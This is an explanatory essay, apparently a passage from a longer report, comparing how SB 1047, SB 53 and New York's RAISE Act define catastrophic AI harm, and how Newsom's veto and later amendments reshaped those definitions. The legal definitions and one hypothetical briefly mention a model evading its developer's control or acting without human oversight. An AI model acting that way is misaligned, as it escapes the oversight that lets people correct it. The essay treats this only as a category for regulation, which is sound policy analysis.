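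Brookings thought the new standard was probably less strict but more predictable, since courts have applied it for centuries. The final bill also listed factors for judges to consider, including the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. That comparison partly answers the complaint about missing standards, because a developer that did as much as its rivals would have had good evidence of care. The evidence would not have been conclusive, and the comparison would have protected every laboratory if they all became careless together.

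The ban on release in section 22603(c) did not change in this way. It depended only on whether an unreasonable risk remained, and it did not mention care. A developer who took sensible precautions could still have been forbidden to release the model if those precautions were not enough.

### Two predictions

In the May open letter, Wiener predicted that if frontier models never developed extremely hazardous capabilities, their developers would have "minimal obligations under this bill beyond testing". At the time, the bill's "limited duty exemption" released developers from most duties if they could show that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Industry groups already considered this exemption inadequate. In a joint letter that month, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), they pointed out that a developer had to meet the full requirements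 until it established that its model qualified.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June. Under the enrolled bill, the developer of a model that passed every test would still have had the other duties, from the protocol to the annual audit, and would have had to keep its records for five years after the model was withdrawn. The work would have been lighter for a harmless model, which needs few safeguards, but Wiener's prediction was no longer true of the bill that passed.

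SB 1047 would cover fewer models now. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the model's training was expensive enough for SB 1047 to cover it, Anthropic would have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before release and tell the Attorney General what risk remained. The bill would have allowed the release if the safeguards reduced the risk to a reasonable level.

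Andreessen Horowitz made the second prediction, calling it "a virtual certainty" that the size threshold would soon cover a large number of start-ups. It cited figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put growth in the computing used to train AI models at 4.1 times a year. Three models had already passed 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier. But the bill used that threshold only for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Developers had trained the three models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, from scratch, so the bill would have covered them only if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million.

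The firm was right that 10^26 operations would not remain a high threshold for long. At the growth rate the firm gave, a model trained with a tenth as much computing would have a successor above the threshold in about 20 months. But as computing gets cheaper, developers can reach 10^26 operations for less money, so the $100 million condition excludes more models. The firm compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that would now apply to a smartphone. Those controls counted only operations, but SB 1047 also had a price condition, which a model that cost as little as a smartphone could never have met.

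The bill could have covered many start-ups only if their spending had risen. The firm noted that several of its own start-ups had raised well over $100 million to pay for training, but the bill measured how much a company spent on computing for a single model, not how much it raised. Only a few richly funded young companies would have crossed the line. Anthropic, founded in 2021, expected to be one of them.

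On fine-tuning, a16z had a better case than its critics allowed. It wrote that the bill covered fine-tuned models "regardless of training costs", and Brookings called this a misreading. As of 2 August, the bill covered fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which was far beyond most start-ups, but it set no minimum cost. As computing became cheaper, smaller companies might eventually have reached that threshold. The amendments two weeks later added the $10 million minimum, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported as one of Wiener's responses to open-source developers' concerns. But a16z was wrong that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The safety duties fell on developers, and someone who made a small change to a downloaded model was not its developer.

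## What did the veto and later laws make of the threshold?

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) criticised SB 1047's threshold for model size. He described the bill's aim as preventing "catastrophic harm" and did not object to how the bill defined that harm. He did not mention the $500 million figure or the catch-all clause. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve.

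Newsom came closest to addressing the list of harms when he asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and praised federal work on "demonstrable risks". This may suggest that he thought some of the listed catastrophes were speculative. His silence on the wording doesn't prove that he was happy with it, because a veto message is a short political document that needs to give only enough reasons to justify the decision.

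### Too few models and too many uses

Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered too few models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that the bill gave developers of smaller models no safety duties, however dangerous their models were. But this is an odd reason for a veto, because the veto also left developers of the largest models without those duties. Extending the bill to smaller models would also have brought in the start-ups that its opponents wanted to protect.

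The second charge was that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", as long as a large system performed them. The California Legislature attached the duties to the model, whatever its use. Suppose a retailer spent $150 million on computing to train a model and used it only to sort customers' emails. The retailer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, build a way to shut the model down, test whether it could help with a bioweapon and hire an auditor every year. The charge is fair for that retailer. The short list of harms would have limited what it had to test for, but it would still have had to test.

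Few companies would train such a large model just to sort emails, though. A developer that spends over $100 million usually wants a general model, and one that can sort emails may also be able to answer questions about pathogens. Exempting the model because it is used for email would not reduce that risk.

A developer that had sent the Attorney General a first statement of compliance for a model did not have to send another for each derivative, so it did not have to repeat that step whenever it added a function. A company that put someone else's finished model into its email program was not a developer and had no safety duties. The safeguards only had to be "appropriate", so a harmless model needed few. Newsom's criticism was valid for the fixed paperwork, but much less so for the precautions.

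Newsom also wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Such a law would cover a hospital's triage software or a bank's lending model, where the typical victim is one patient or borrower. It might regulate fewer uses of large models, but it would apply to much smaller harms than SB 1047 did.

Wiener replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both complaints can be true, since a bill can cover too little and still require too much of what it covers. Wiener also said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill, and that complaint is harder to answer. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in evidence "patently absurd".

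Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, objected that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That description understates the bill, which also required reasonable care and banned some releases. It fits the law Newsom signed a year later much better.

Earlier in September, Newsom said at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that California must lead on AI regulation while Congress did not act. But he also said that the bill "can have a chilling effect on the industry", according to KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* (2024). Vague definitions, audits and lawsuits can all chill an industry, so it's unclear from the remark which part of the bill worried him.

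### The definitions that came next

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

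- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, S. 6953-B, kept the term "critical harm" and required the harm to come about in one of two ways, through a weapon of one of the same four types or through a model committing a crime with no meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* then repealed the original text and adopted California's definition almost word for word. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according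 to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 |
| Dollar figure | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and for models acting on their own | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Same as SB 53 |
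| Must one incident cause the damage? | No; a series of cyberattacks counts together | Yes | No | Yes |
| Catch-all clause | Yes | No | No | No |
| Exclusions | Information an ordinary person could find; other software, if the model did not contribute materially; harm not linked to the developer's own acts | Information public in a substantially similar form; lawful federal activity; other software, as in SB 1047; loss of share value | Harm by another person, unless the developer's acts were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable | Same as SB 53 |
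| Main duties that depend on the definition | Write a protocol, test, take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a risk framework; publish summaries of assessments; report on internal use and some incidents | Write a protocol, test, add safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Close to SB 53, with more detail in the framework and faster incident reports |

### Which complaints the drafters met

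SB 53 addressed several of the 2024 complaints about wording. It replaced "mass casualties" with a number. It also dropped the catch-all clause and excluded lawful federal activity, the two changes to the definition that Anthropic had requested and Wiener had not made. Finally, it fixed the drafting flaw in the whistleblower clause by giving that chapter a separate definition that applies to general-purpose models of any size.

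One objection to the single-incident rule was that many small attacks could add up to a catastrophe. The draft bill still referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The final text keeps only "single incident", so a long campaign of smaller attacks could now fall outside the law, however large the total damage.

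SB 53's shorter list of crimes also addresses much of the worry about unintended harm. It omits unlawfully causing a fire and involuntary manslaughter, the crimes in the Camp Fire case, so a model that started such a fire would usually not meet the definition unless it had also evaded control.

SB 53 would probably also exclude the ransomware attacks on 60 hospitals imagined earlier. The $700 million in damage is below its threshold, and a court might treat the attacks as 60 separate incidents. Even a single attack that killed 200 patients would probably fall outside the definition, because people would have carried it out and the model would only have helped them. The July draft had covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, but the final text covers only those that attack without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 therefore largely leaves out criminals using a model's instructions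 to attack critical infrastructure, a harm that SB 1047's supporters had put near the top of their list.

In other cases SB 53 is wider than SB 1047. Its dollar figure also applies to weapons, so the $2 billion clean-up after a scattering of radioactive powder probably counts if a model gave expert help. That clean-up fell outside SB 1047's item on weapons. A model that escaped its developer's control and accidentally wrecked $2 billion of equipment would also count, even without a crime. SB 53 doesn't adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, so the threshold will slowly fall in real terms.

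SB 53 is still vague in places. It does not define "expert-level assistance", "meaningful" oversight, "cyberattack" or "evading the control". It defines property as tangible or intangible and excludes falls in share value, but people could still dispute whether a factory's lost sales count. It also does not explain how a court should decide whether software has committed murder, which requires a state of mind.

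### What the drafters said they were doing

The July analysis built on the work of a group that Newsom had set up after the veto, led by Fei-Fei Li and two others. The group recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, the same idea that Wiener had used to defend SB 1047's list. The committee used this idea to justify the listed capabilities, arguing that each had required expert knowledge before the largest models existed. It called the numbers a "high threshold" that would capture "only the most dire situations".

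The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, listed thirteen ways in which amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Two of them, tighter definitions and new exemptions, bear directly on the definition of catastrophic risk. Most of the rest concern who must comply, what they must do and what happens if they don't. For example, the amendments removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

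The same amendments lowered the casualty figure from more than 100 people to more than 50. This widened the definition, although the amendments narrowed nearly everything else.

### Did the wording sink SB 1047?

SB 53 changed SB 1047's duties more than its definition, so the revised definition may not be why Newsom signed the later bill. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, but the developer largely decides what the framework requires. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require developers to take reasonable care against catastrophe or ban the release of a dangerous model. If a developer breaks its own rules, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation, a tenth of SB 1047's cap for a first violation involving a $100 million model. The committee called SB 53's enforcement "much more lenient".

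In its letter supporting SB 53, which the committee reprinted, Anthropic praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It did not cite the bill's lack of a catch-all clause as a reason for its support.

Both of Newsom's objections in the veto message also apply to SB 53. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, even though its findings state that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. Like SB 1047, it applies whether a model is used to sort emails or design drugs. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised the objection about size in September 2025, quoting the governor's own working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based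 on a developer's general characteristics, but Newsom signed the bill. Perhaps he minded a size threshold less when the duties attached to it were light, or perhaps his main reasons for vetoing SB 1047 were not the ones he gave in the message.

New York's original RAISE Act defined critical harm more tightly than SB 1047, with no catch-all clause and a $1 billion threshold, double SB 1047's. It still imposed strict duties, including a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise removed the ban on release and lowered the fines. This suggests that a tighter definition was not enough to win over a governor while the duties stayed strict, but the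 evidence is weak because Hochul may simply have wanted companies to face the same rules in both states.

New York's amended act copied California's definition as part of a political bargain, before anyone had much experience applying it, so the adoption is not independent evidence that the definition works well.

Official figures on that experience are not yet available. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027. New York's Department of Financial Services must start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The totals may reveal little about the harm threshold, because both states also count some incidents that injure only one person, such as a loss of control over a model. Unless the agencies count those separately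 from incidents whose definition depends on catastrophic risk, the summaries will not show how often the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion made a difference.
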